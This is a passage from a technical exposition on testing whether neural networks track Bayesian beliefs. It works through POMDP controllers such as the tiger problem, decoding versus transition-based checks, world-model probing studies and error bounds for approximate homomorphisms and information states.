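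Their central equation applies to every machine state m, every observation o and every state m′ that the machine can move to when o arrives. For each hidden state s′, it requires that

Σₛ φ(m)(s) T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) = φ(m′)(s′) Pr(o | a, φ(m)), with a = G(m).

The left side is the probability of observing o and ending in s′ under the belief assigned to m. The right side is the probability of o multiplied by the new belief in s′. If o is possible, dividing both sides by its probability gives Bayes' rule. If o is impossible, both sides are zero, so the machine may move to any state.

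To count as solving a POMDP, the machine must also output the optimal action for the belief assigned to its current state. Biehl and Virgo's main proposition is that the assigned beliefs then follow the same update built into the optimal policy: φ(m′) = B(φ(m), G(m), o) whenever o is possible. V\*(φ(m)) is therefore an optimal value function on the machine's states, so the machine is optimal in the same sense as one that stores beliefs directly.

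The equation also allows for machines that update at random. Every state that can follow m after the observation o must have the same belief, so randomness can affect which of these states the machine enters but not what it believes. Virgo and colleagues show that this is restrictive for finite machines, because if any state can follow any other after any input, all the states must have the same belief.

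The biggest difference from the three conditions above is that Biehl and Virgo deliberately don't require a consistent interpretation to be true of the world. Consistency depends on the machine and the proposed model, not on the real environment. For example, Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that receives two kinds of input and stores how many more it has received of one than of the other. They interpret it as inferring which of two particular biases a coin has. This interpretation remains consistent even if the coin is fair or there is no coin. A researcher who trained the network in a known environment can require the interpretation to use the true model and prior. The induction then shows that the beliefs are correct as well as consistent.

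Biehl and Virgo prove that their definition has a nontrivial instance by building a machine for a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The problem has two hidden states, two actions and two observations. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which represents the probability of hidden state 1 under the map. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

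We can check one of the machine's updates by hand. At m = 0, hidden state 2 is certain and the machine takes action 1, which leads to each hidden state with probability 1/2. Observation 1 then has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. After observation 1, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4, which matches the machine's update from 0 to 1/4.

The policy in this example is optimal only if the payoffs Biehl and Virgo list as rewards are treated as costs. When hidden state 1 is certain, the machine takes action 2, with a listed payoff of 0, over action 1, with a listed payoff of 4, and later payoffs cannot make up the difference. The machine also stores the belief almost directly, so the example doesn't show how the definition applies to a machine whose states look nothing like probabilities.

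### The tiger problem

The tiger problem is small enough to check completely. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman's *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* describes an agent that can listen or open one of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Listening indicates the tiger's location correctly with probability 0.85. In the usual version, the reward is −1 for listening, 10 for finding the treasure, and −100 for opening the tiger's door, with a discount factor of 0.95. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem restarts.

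The belief here is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left, which starts at 0.5. As in the environment with one hidden bit, it depends only on the lead, which is how many more sounds have come from the left than from the right since the last door opened. Each additional sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The probability is 0.85 when the left leads by one sound, 0.97 when it leads by two and 0.995 when it leads by three.

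If the agent opens the right-hand door when the left leads by one, its expected payoff is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. When the left leads by two, it is 6.7. A lead of three would raise it to 9.4, but listening again subtracts 1 from the payoff and delays the reward, and the next sound may come from the right. When all later rounds are counted, opening at a lead of two is worth 25.1 and listening once more is worth 24.4. The optimal agent therefore listens until one side leads by two and then opens the other door.

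Cassandra and colleagues represent this kind of policy as a graph that an agent can follow without computing any beliefs. For the tiger problem, the graph has five nodes, which we can treat as the states of a controller:

| Controller state | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Action | Next state if it hears left | Next state if it hears right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two right | 0.03 | open left door | level | level |
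| one right | 0.15 | listen | level | two right |
| level | 0.5 | listen | one left | one right |
| one left | 0.85 | listen | two left | level |
| two left | 0.97 | open right door | level | level |

The second column is the map φ. The controller starts at "level", which maps to the prior of 0.5. Each transition in the table agrees with Bayes' rule, including those after a door opens, when the sound carries no information about the tiger's new position. No two controller states map to the same belief, so the action is a function of the belief. The controller meets all three conditions, even though nobody programmed it to store probabilities.

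The transitions after a door opens are worth checking separately. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier published version of their belief program corrected the belief for each new observation but omitted the other half of the Bayes update, which accounts for the effect of the action. Listening does not move the tiger, so in this problem such a program would still give the correct belief after any sequence of sounds. The error would appear only after the agent opened a door, when the belief would stay at 0.97 instead of returning to 0.5. An agent acting on that belief would immediately open the same door again, with an expected payoff of −45.

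The same five-state controller also shows how beliefs can be consistent but wrong. Suppose we move it to a building where listening is only 65 per cent reliable. Its transitions haven't changed, so we can still interpret it consistently under the old model, in which two sounds from the left give a probability of 0.97. The true probability is now 0.78, and opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of −14.7.

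### Which histories count

So far the controller has chosen its own actions, and it has always opened a door once the lead reached two. Now suppose an experimenter forces it to keep listening. The table doesn't specify what happens to "two left" after another sound, because the optimal policy never listens in that state. One simple fix is to treat the controller as a counter that stops at two, so that another sound from the left leaves it at "two left" and a sound from the right takes it back to "one left".

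| Sounds heard | Controller state | Actual lead of the left | Probability that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | one left | 1 | 0.85 |
| left, left | two left | 2 | 0.97 |
| left, left, left | two left | 3 | 0.995 |
| left, left, left, right | one left | 2 | 0.97 |

The histories "left" and "left, left, left, right" both leave the controller in the state "one left", but their correct beliefs are 0.85 and 0.97. A map can assign only one belief to each state, so none exists from this controller to the beliefs once we include these histories. The lost information can also lead to a worse decision. If the experimenter returns control to the agent after the fourth sound, the controller listens again, although opening the right-hand door would now be better.

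A counter with no cap would have passed, because its state is the lead itself, which determines the belief after any run of sounds, as in the coin example from Virgo and colleagues. If both counters reset when a door opens, they behave identically whenever they choose their own actions, because the lead then never goes beyond two. We could not tell which counter an agent uses from any record of its ordinary behaviour, however long.

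The researcher therefore has to specify which histories the condition covers. The on-policy version includes only histories that can occur when the network chooses its own actions. The all-history version includes every sequence of actions, with every sequence of observations that could follow. Covering all histories usually increases the number of reachable states and requires the network to receive its actions as inputs. If an experimenter opened a door and the network received no sign of it, the correct belief would return to 0.5, but the network could not update to match.

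Biehl and Virgo's definition falls between the two. Their equation covers every machine state, including states the machine never reaches, but at each state it covers only the action the machine takes there. The five-state controller can satisfy the equation without any rule for listening at "two left".

The two versions also support different conclusions about value. The full homomorphism onto the belief MDP needs the all-history version, because the Bellman equation compares every action, including ones that the agent will never choose. The on-policy version is enough to show that an agent achieves the optimal value, provided that its action at each state m is optimal for φ(m). Its expected total reward, V(m), satisfies

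V(m) = r(φ(m), a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, φ(m)) V(F(m, a, o)), with a = G(m).

This equation involves no other actions, and V\*(φ(m)) is its only bounded solution.

Acting optimally does not require the all-history version, because an agent's expected reward is an average over the histories that its own policy produces. Changing what the network would do after other histories does not affect this average. If training rewards only the agent's total reward, the capped and uncapped counters score equally well once the policy is optimal. Random actions during training can create some pressure to handle a wider set of histories, but only those that occur.

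Optimal action doesn't require even the on-policy version. The tiger controller happens to have one state for each belief it encounters. But Cassandra and colleagues also describe an agent in a four-by-four grid that can recognise only the goal, in the bottom right corner. Its optimal controller has just two states and alternates between moving down and right until it reaches the goal. Suppose the agent starts on a random square other than the goal, and its moves always succeed unless a wall blocks them. On its first move down, it has a 4 in 15 chance of being in the top row. By its second, it has already moved down once, so it can't be in the top row. The controller is in the same state both times, so no map from its states to beliefs exists, even for histories produced by its own optimal policy.

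The output condition can also fail, because an optimal policy need not be a function of the belief when actions are tied. Suppose the tiger agent has two listening devices that are equally reliable and reduce its reward by the same amount, and it switches to the other device each time it opens a door. The policy is still optimal, but at a belief of 0.5 the agent sometimes uses one device and sometimes the other. This contradicts Chattopadhayay and Halder, who write that any optimal policy must be a function of the belief on the histories it produces. At least one optimal policy is a function of the belief, but others may not be.

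A homomorphism preserves more than good decisions require. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that a homomorphic mapping is sufficient for the optimal policy to carry over. Such a mapping isn't necessary, and Majeed and Hutter (2018) study what can replace it in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*. They treat each history as a separate state and ask which histories an agent can safely merge.

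In one of Majeed and Hutter's examples, an agent moves through a grid that is nearly symmetrical about a diagonal, so the agent can treat mirror-image squares as one. They then change one square so that "up" moves the agent down and "down" moves it up, and adjust the immediate rewards to compensate. The square now leads to different places from its mirror image, so a homomorphism could no longer merge the two. But each action still has almost the same long-run value as its counterpart in the other square, and an agent that merges the squares loses little. Majeed and Hutter prove that merging states with similar action values can still give a near-optimal policy. They find no equally strong guarantee when only the overall values of the merged states are close.

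As with the choice of target, the right version depends on the claim. A claim about what the network would track if someone else controlled its actions, or if its goals changed, needs the all-history version. Suppose the penalty for opening the tiger's door rises from 100 to 1,000. Opening the door that is probably safe then has an expected payoff of −20.5 at a lead of two and 4.5 at a lead of three. An agent with an uncapped counter could adapt by changing only the rule that turns its state into an action. The capped counter has the same state at both leads, so its agent would also need to change how it updates its memory.

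## What the test adds to decoding

If a decoder reads the exact belief from the network's state after every possible history, the update condition holds automatically and the test adds nothing. Researchers rarely have such a decoder for a trained network. They fit a decoder to a sample of histories of limited length, measure its average accuracy, and often restrict it to linear functions. Averaging and limited length can hide faults in how the network updates, and a linear decoder can miss a belief that the network does track.

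### When decoding is exact

Write mₕ for the network state after history h, and bₕ for the correct belief. Suppose a function φ satisfies φ(mₕ) = bₕ for every possible history. Take any reachable state m and any input x that is possible under the belief φ(m). Some possible history h produces m, so φ(m) = bₕ. Since x can follow h, the longer history hx is also possible, and φ is exact there too:

φ(F(m, x)) = φ(mₕₓ) = bₕₓ = B(bₕ, x) = B(φ(m), x).

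This is the update condition, and the empty history gives the starting condition. Conversely, a map that meets both conditions decodes exactly, by the earlier induction.

The proof holds only for reachable states. Cifuentes likewise assumes that every machine state is reachable before proving that predictive machines map onto the epsilon-transducer. Decoding and the update condition must also cover the same histories. In the tiger problem, the capped counter passes both tests when the agent chooses its own actions but fails both when an experimenter forces the agent to keep listening.

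Neither requirement covers the output, which may depend on something other than the belief. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a partial mismatch between belief and output in networks trained on sequences of board-game moves. The researchers used a probe to read the board from each network, then listed the legal moves on that board. This list agreed better with the truly legal moves than with the moves the network gave a non-negligible probability.

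### Faults that an average hides

Consider a network for the even process that stores only the ten most recent symbols. These symbols determine the hidden state if they include a 0, but not if they are all 1s. In a long sequence, they are all 1s at one step in 32. At those steps a decoder does best by always answering A, which is right two thirds of the time. At the other steps it can always be right, so the best possible overall accuracy is 31/32 + 2/3 × 1/32 = 95/96, or about 99 per cent.

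Yet no map from this network to the beliefs exists. When the window holds ten 1s and another 1 arrives, the oldest 1 drops out and the window stays the same, while the true state switches:

| History | Window | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then nine 1s | 0111111111 | B |
| 0, then ten 1s | 1111111111 | A |
| 0, then eleven 1s | 1111111111 | B |
| 0, then twelve 1s | 1111111111 | A |

A longer window raises the decoder's accuracy, but one window still leaves the state undetermined. With twenty symbols, that window occurs at one step in 1,024, and the decoder is right 99.97 per cent of the time. Decoding accuracy can therefore be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent even when no exact map exists.

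We can find the problem by checking the transitions one by one. The even process can produce 232 different ten-symbol windows, which have 376 transitions, one for each window and possible next symbol. If we use the decoder as the map, 375 of them agree with Bayes' rule. The exception is the window of ten 1s followed by another 1. The map gives A both before and after that last 1, but Bayes' rule requires B after it.

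Mapping the window of ten 1s to a different belief doesn't help. If the map gives B, Bayes' rule requires A after the next 1, but the window is still ten 1s, so the map still gives B. One uncertain belief, with a probability of about 0.59 for A, would stay the same after a 1. But the window 0111111111 maps to B, and another 1 turns it into the window of ten 1s, which must therefore map to A with certainty.

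The check finds the faulty transition because it tests each transition separately. That transition makes up only one step in 48 of ordinary data, so an average over all steps would be about 98 per cent, almost as reassuring as the decoding score.

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, define averages of both kinds. They trained recurrent networks to recognise about 500 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite machine can recognise. They fitted decoders from the network states to the states of the smallest machine for each language, or to groups of those states. Their "decoding accuracy" is the share of steps at which the decoder gives the right answer. Their "transitional accuracy" is the share at which decoding the network's next state gives the same result as updating the decoded current state. They note that a decoder for grouped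 states can have high decoding accuracy even if the map to individual states does not preserve transitions. Both averages are high for a network like the ten-symbol window, so a researcher would also need to look at the worst transition.

### The same gap in trained networks

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence starts with the origin and destination, so the origin and the turns so far determine the current intersection, and the correct belief about it is always certain. A linear probe identified the current intersection in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the type of route in the training data.

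The researchers then took pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and compared the continuations that the network allowed after each. If a map from the network's states to intersections and destinations met all three conditions, both routes would leave the network in states that map to the same intersection and destination, so its outputs would match. The same would hold after each identical turn that followed, so the two sets of continuations would be identical. They were identical for 10 per cent of pairs when the network was trained on shortest routes, 5 per cent when it was trained on slightly varied shortest routes, and 50 per cent when it was trained on random routes.

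The networks trained on shortest routes also performed poorly on detours. When the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with the valid turn that the network ranked lowest, the share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 6 per cent, even though a probe can read the current location from the network 91 per cent of the time.

The low matching scores need careful interpretation because they depend on a cutoff and vary between experiments. Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 0.01. A pair of routes therefore failed if a turn had a probability of 0.011 after one and 0.009 after the other, however well the rest agreed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared generated continuations for Manhattan rides and reports that a standard transformer gave identical ones for 65 per cent of pairs, while the best network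 reached 71 per cent. The standard transformer scored perfectly on a test of whether its next turn was legal, so even in this experiment the simpler test missed mismatches in about a third of the pairs.

A mismatch between continuations also doesn't show whether the error comes from the updates or the outputs. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) gives some evidence that it comes from the updates. In 146 trials, 94 pairs failed, and the failures tended to have more distant goals. A network that had the right location at the start of a continuation sometimes lost it before the end. The continuations led to rides far from the training data, where the network updated its position more weakly. A decoder applied only at the start would have found the correct intersection and missed the later error.

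### Histories longer than any tested

The ten-symbol network holds its whole history for the first ten steps, so a table can decode the exact belief after any of the 596 possible histories of up to ten symbols. This stops working once histories reach eleven symbols. The correct belief is (2/3, 1/3) after ten 1s from the start but (1, 0) after a 0 followed by ten 1s, and the network stores the same ten symbols in both cases. Testing all 75,001 possible histories of up to twenty symbols would expose this failure, but a network that stores twenty symbols would still pass.

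The exact four-state belief machine needs far fewer checks. Either symbol can occur from (2/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0), but only a 1 can occur from (0, 1), so there are seven transitions to check. If the starting belief is right and all seven agree with Bayes' rule, the induction proves that the machine is in the correct belief state after a history of any length.

Decoding each of the four states once can miss a wrong transition. Suppose a faulty copy stays at (0, 1) when a 1 arrives, although it should move to (1, 0). The shortest histories that lead to the four states (nothing, 1, 0 and 01) all still decode correctly, and the error appears only after 011. A decoding test finds the error only if the researcher happens to include such a history, whereas the list of seven transitions always includes the faulty one.

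This guarantee depends on having a complete list of the network's states. A trained network with real-valued vectors may keep reaching new states, so a researcher has to sample its transitions or prove something about whole regions of its states. A sampled check can miss a rare fault, as a decoder can, but it allows a more directed search. The researcher can return the network to any recorded state and try each possible input, so inputs that rarely follow that state in the data are tested as often as common ones.

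### Coordinates chosen in advance

The linear regression that Shai and colleagues used can fail completely after a small change in how a network stores the same information.

Suppose a network reads sequences from the even process that begin just after a 0, so the process starts in A. The network stores two bits. The first, u, is 0 after an even number of symbols and 1 after an odd number. The second, v, is 0 when the process is in A and 1 when it is in B. A linear decoder can read the belief as (1 − v, v).

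Now replace v with a bit w that is 0 if u and v are equal and 1 if they differ. This re-encoding is invertible, since u and w together determine v:

| u | w | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 1 | A |

In a long sequence, u is 0 half the time in each hidden state, and so is w. Neither bit is correlated with the hidden state, so linear regression gives both a weight of zero. It returns the constant belief (2/3, 1/3), which an observer would have before seeing any symbols.

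The homomorphism is unaffected. Let the map send a network state to A if u and w are equal, and to B if they differ. When the input is 1, u flips and w stays the same, so the mapped state switches. When the input is 0, u flips and w takes u's new value, so the mapped state is A. Both updates agree with Bayes' rule.

A decoder that can use any four-row table would also read the re-encoded network perfectly. The gain in this example therefore comes from allowing more kinds of map, and a researcher could get it without checking any updates. Allowing more kinds of map may also help less often than the example suggests, since Michalenko and colleagues found that nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones across the regular languages they tested.

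Fixed coordinates can also distort a test of updates. In *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, Yang (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-4B on prompts about containers that someone empties or fills with a colour. A probe read the container's state correctly 83 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for a control with random labels. Yang then fitted one affine map per action to predict the activations after the action from those before it. Applying two of these maps in sequence to unfamiliar containers gave an average error of 0.81, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. A single affine map fitted to both actions together had an error of 0.44.

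These results show that a readable state does not guarantee a reusable affine rule for each action. They do not show that Qwen3-4B fails the update condition, because that condition allows the network's update to take any form. Yang also used activations only from the prompt's last token, which are just part of what a transformer carries forward. His calibration shows that the error can depend heavily on the coordinates. He built an artificial system with known, exact actions and rotated the coordinates of the held-out states. Under the strongest rotation, the median single-action error rose from almost zero to 0.81, while a decoder still identified every state.

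### States that no history reaches

A researcher scores a decoder by comparing its answer with the correct belief for a history, so the decoder can't be scored at a state that no history leads to. The update condition uses only the state, the next input and the map. A researcher can therefore check it at these states too, provided that the map covers them. These states matter when noise disturbs a network, or when a researcher overwrites part of its state to see how its behaviour changes.

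Suppose two machines for the even process each store p, the probability that the next symbol is 1. Histories produce only the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. After a 1, one machine computes the new p as 1/(2p). The other rounds p to the nearest of the four values and looks up the new p in a table. After a 0, both set p to 1/2. The two machines store the same p after every possible history, and the formula (2 − 2p, 2p − 1) decodes the exact belief from both.

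A researcher can tell the two machines apart by setting p to 0.6, which the formula maps to the belief (0.8, 0.2). After a 1, Bayes' rule updates this belief to (1/3, 2/3), which corresponds to p = 5/6. The machine that computes 1/(2p) also moves to 5/6. The other machine rounds 0.6 to 2/3 and then moves to 3/4, which corresponds to the belief (1/2, 1/2). So only the first machine applies Bayes' rule to a belief it has never encountered.

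The comparison is meaningful only if the researcher fixes the formula before looking at the unreached states. If the map could first round p to the nearest of the four values, the lookup machine would pass everywhere. A failure at p = 0.6 does not affect ordinary predictions, so it counts against a claim about what the machine would do under intervention, not against the claim that it tracks beliefs on real histories. Yang cautions that successfully replacing one activation with another shows that the network's output can use the new activation, but the network may never make that transition by itself.

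### A definition without updates

Some researchers leave updates out on purpose. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model", define a world model by a map from the network's internal state to a simplified image of the world. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the input it produces, and f₁(α(w)) the network's internal state. The network contains a world model if there are functions g and φ₁ such that

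g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w) for every w.

Here φ₁ simplifies the world directly, and g recovers the same simplified image from inside the network. Both must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. Often g is linear, and φ₁ can be a judgement that people find easy to make. Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude cases that follow trivially from the network's input or its task.

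One of their examples is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer's sentiment was positive or negative. Here g reads off that neuron, and φ₁ is a human label for the sentiment. Setting the neuron to 0 or 1 made the network write negative or positive text, which showed that the output depended on it.

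Testing this network for belief updates would be very hard, because a researcher would need the probability of every next character given the reviewer's mood, and nobody has such a model of reviewers. The simple-map definition needs only labelled examples. It also covers feedforward networks, such as a digit classifier, which process no sequence and so have nothing to update. And it can apply to a single layer of a large network, while the update condition needs everything the network carries forward. These are good reasons for starting with a simple map, especially outside small artificial problems.

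For sequences, the definition implies the update condition if w stands for a complete history, φ₁(w) is the correct belief, and the equation holds exactly for every possible history. This follows from the proof at the start of this section. But Li and colleagues point out that few networks perform their task perfectly, and they accept a good approximation. The ten-symbol network can meet this looser standard. If it has a separate unit for each window, a linear g can read the hidden state with 99 per cent accuracy, even though one window does not correspond to a consistent belief.

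Li and colleagues also discuss a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera pictures and contains a simplified floor plan. Suppose the network works out the robot's position from each picture alone, without any memory. A decoder tested on clear pictures will find the correct position every time. If something then covers the camera while the robot keeps moving, the correct belief should shift and spread out, but the network has no stored belief to update. The update condition specifies what must follow a black picture, as long as black pictures are among the possible inputs. A decoder reveals the problem only if the researcher thinks to test it with the camera covered. Li and colleagues describe a joint account of states, actions and their results as an important extension of their work.

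A researcher who has already fitted g can begin the test without further fitting by using g as the map φ and checking how its output changes after each possible input. This still requires a model that specifies the correct update, which is available for the even process and the streets of Manhattan, but not for the mood of someone writing a review.

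## Approximate maps and their error bounds

A trained network's updates almost never match Bayes' rule exactly. Training uses finite data, so even a network that has learned a process well will be slightly off at most steps. Several theorems bound how much these small errors can affect the network's predictions and rewards. Other results show that good behaviour implies a nearly exact map, but they hold under much narrower conditions.

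### The error in one step

When input x arrives at network state m, the one-step defect is the distance between φ(F(m, x)), the belief obtained by updating the network and then mapping its state, and B(φ(m), x), the belief obtained by mapping the state and then updating the belief. A common distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It equals the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For two beliefs about the even process, it is the absolute difference between their probabilities of A.

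If p is set to 0.6 and a 1 arrives, the machine that rounds p before looking up its next value moves to (1/2, 1/2) instead of (1/3, 2/3), which is a defect of 1/6. The network that stores the last ten symbols has a defect of 1 on its one faulty transition and 0 on all the others, so its average defect on ordinary data is only about 0.02. The theorems require a bound on the largest defect, and a researcher who samples a network's states may miss the transition where it occurs.

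Cifuentes combines the errors in the update and the output into one number, ε. The network generates its own sequence by drawing each symbol from its predicted probabilities and taking that symbol as its next input. From state m, this gives a joint distribution over the next symbol and the target state that the network's next state maps to. The target machine has its own joint distribution from φ(m). The map is an ε-homomorphism if these two distributions are within ε of each other in total variation for every network state and every action, and the starting distributions are also within ε. When ε is 0, the homomorphism is exact.

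For example, we can map the four belief states of the even process onto a machine with only the states A and B that starts in A. The map sends (1, 0) and (2/3, 1/3) to A, and (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) to B. Only the two uncertain beliefs cause errors. From (1/2, 1/2), a 0 comes next with probability 1/4, but from B it never does, so the distance is 1/4. From (2/3, 1/3), the distance is 1/6. The map is therefore an ε-homomorphism with ε = 1/4.

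The joint distribution gives less weight to errors that follow unlikely symbols. If a symbol has probability 0.01 and leads to the wrong state, it adds only 0.01 to ε, although the one-step defect for that input may be 1. But rare states count as much as common ones. When the ten-symbol network holds ten 1s, its best prediction gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, and after that 1 it stays in the same state. No belief state of the even process stays the same after a 1, so ε is at least 2/3 for every possible map. A longer window makes this state rarer but does not reduce ε below 2/3.

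This definition also treats target states as either the same or different. If the correct next belief is 0.85 and the network's state maps to 0.8501, the definition counts this as a complete miss. That is reasonable when the target is a short list of causal states, because the map can send each network state to the nearest one. For a continuous range of beliefs, it makes more sense to measure how far apart the two beliefs are.

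### From one step to a whole sequence

Cifuentes proves that when maps are composed, the total error is at most the sum of their errors. If a network maps onto the four-state belief machine with an error of 0.01, following that map with the one onto the two-state machine gives a total error of at most 0.26. The proof relies on merging states never increasing the total variation distance between two distributions. Cifuentes notes that the result may not hold for other distances.

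A small ε also limits how differently the two machines can behave. Suppose both machines use the same actions and symbols, and the map reaches every target state. Then for any sequence of n actions, the distributions of the n resulting symbols differ by at most (n + 1)ε. The starting distributions contribute at most ε, and each step adds at most another ε. The difference from earlier steps doesn't grow, because applying the same random transition to two distributions can't move them further apart.

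To compare the machines over all lengths at once, Cifuentes takes the largest difference for each n, multiplies it by γⁿ, where γ is again a discount factor, and adds up the results. The total is at most

ε Σₙ (n + 1)γⁿ = ε / (1 − γ)².

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.1. This is a strong guarantee, since the discounted difference could be as large as 9 if the machines disagreed completely from the first symbol. With γ = 0.99, the same ε gives a bound of 10, and the largest possible difference is 99. If ε rises to 0.01 while γ stays at 0.99, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed 99.

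Without discounting, even a tiny ε can lead to the largest possible difference. Cifuentes gives a three-state machine that maps onto a two-state machine with an error of ε, although the largest difference over all lengths is 1 for every ε above 0. A pair of one-state machines is enough to show how this can happen. One always outputs 0. The other outputs 1 with probability ε at each step and 0 otherwise. Over n steps, the difference between them is the probability that the second machine has output at least one 1, which is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this gives:

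| Steps | Actual difference | Bound, (n + 1)ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 1 (no guarantee) |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 1 (no guarantee) |

The discounted difference is also close to its bound here, at 0.089 compared with 0.1 for γ = 0.9. The total difference reaches 0.993 after 5,000 steps because a single 1 anywhere in the record is enough to tell the machines apart. Each machine still predicts the other well, since their probabilities for the next symbol differ by only 0.001.

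The bound can also be far too high when errors stop early. The two-state machine for the even process starts in A, but the correct starting belief is (2/3, 1/3). The machine's behaviour therefore differs from the true process by at most 1/3 over any number of steps. With ε = 1/4, the bound reaches 1 after three steps because it allows for a new error at every step, although none occur after the first 0.

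The error bound is much looser for linear machines. Cifuentes bounds the error for each symbol separately, then adds up the errors over all possible sequences. With two symbols and ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences and the bound is 6,144ε, compared with 11ε for ordinary machines.

### How an error in the belief travels

These bounds concern the distribution of whole sequences. A researcher may also want to know whether the network's belief is close to the correct one after a particular history. Let b be the correct belief, and let d be the distance between two beliefs. After input x, the new error is at most

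d(φ(F(m, x)), B(φ(m), x)) + d(B(φ(m), x), B(b, x)).

The first term is the one-step defect, and the second is what remains of the old error after a correct update. If correct updates always shrink an error to at most a fraction c of its size, and the defect never exceeds η, then an error that starts below η / (1 − c) stays below it.

Suppose a hidden bit flips with probability 0.1 at every step, and the observer sees nothing. The observer's belief update, often called a filter, then shrinks any existing error to 0.8 of its previous size at each step, because the flips gradually make the starting belief irrelevant. With a defect of 0.01 at every step, the total error never exceeds 0.05.

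In the even process, an error in the network's stored probability persists throughout a run of 1s, even if every update is exactly right. Suppose the process is in state A, so the correct probability that a 1 comes next is 0.5, but the network stores p = 0.51. After a 1, the update formula 1/(2p) gives 0.98 when the correct value is 1, so the error grows from 0.01 to about 0.02. After another 1, the formula gives 0.51 again, and the error keeps alternating between these two sizes until the run ends.

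The error can grow because Bayes' rule conditions on the symbol that arrived as well as applying a random transition, and conditioning can move two beliefs further apart. A 0 removes the error by setting p to 0.5, whatever it was before. Runs of 1s that follow a 0 have an average length of two, and only one in 1,024 reaches twenty, so errors in ordinary data seldom have long to accumulate. If an experimenter supplies the symbols, the runs can be any length.

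An error can also shrink without disappearing. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem starts with a belief of 0.6 that the tiger is on the left, when the correct belief is 0.5. After two sounds from the left, its belief is 0.98 and the correct one is 0.97, so the error is only 0.01. But after two more sounds, this time from the right, the beliefs return to 0.6 and 0.5. Each sound multiplies the odds in both beliefs by the same factor, so the ratio between the two odds stays the same until a door opens. A researcher who checked only confident beliefs would wrongly conclude that the agent had almost corrected its mistake.

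### Bounds on lost reward

For an agent, the important consequence of an inexact map is lost reward. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that plan with an imperfect summary of the history. In one example, a machine wears out, and the agent knows the machine's condition only when it inspects the machine. The condition at the last inspection and the time since then form an exact information state. That time can take infinitely many values, but an agent could approximate it by treating all values above some limit as the same.

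An approximate information state comes with a model that predicts the expected reward and the next summary from the current summary and action. Two numbers measure the model's errors, and both must hold for every history and every action:

- The expected reward is off by at most ε.
- The distribution of the next summary is off by at most δ.

To apply this to a network, we can take φ(m) as the summary and the target decision process as the model. Let V̂ₖ be the value that the agent calculates from the model with k steps left, and let αₖ be the bound on its error. Then

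αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + ε + δ × span(V̂ₖ₋₁), with α₀ = 0.

The span is the difference between the highest and lowest values the model gives to any summary. An error in predicting the next summary matters only as much as the summaries differ in value. This form uses the usual definition of total variation, which includes a factor of one half. Subramanian and colleagues leave that factor out, so their δ is twice as large and they multiply it by half the span.

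An agent that follows the model's best policy loses at most 2αₖ compared with the true optimum. The factor of two arises because the model may undervalue the best action by αₖ and overvalue a worse one by the same amount. The loss can equal this bound. Suppose one lever gives an average reward of 0.55 and another gives 0.45, but the model predicts 0.5 for both. Here ε is 0.05 and δ is 0, so over ten steps the bound on the loss is 1. An agent that always breaks the tie in favour of the worse lever loses 0.1 at every step, or exactly 1 in total.

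Subramanian and colleagues also allow other distances, including the Kantorovich distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. The bound then depends on how steeply the value changes between nearby summaries. This suits beliefs, because mistaking a belief of 0.85 for 0.8501 now counts as a tiny error.

Subramanian and colleagues also show that if a summary can be updated exactly from its previous value, the action and the observation, then the second condition requires only good predictions of the next observation. A network's full state always has such an update, F. So if good predictions of reward and observations can be calculated from the network's state after every history, that state is already an approximate information state, and the guarantee on reward requires no map to beliefs. They also use the two errors as a training objective.

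Two later papers plan for the worst case instead of using probabilities. In *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023), the model predicts a set of possible costs and next summaries. Every member of this set must be within ε of a member of the true set, and vice versa. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) also proves a limit on the lost performance, but calls its learning experiment a toy problem.

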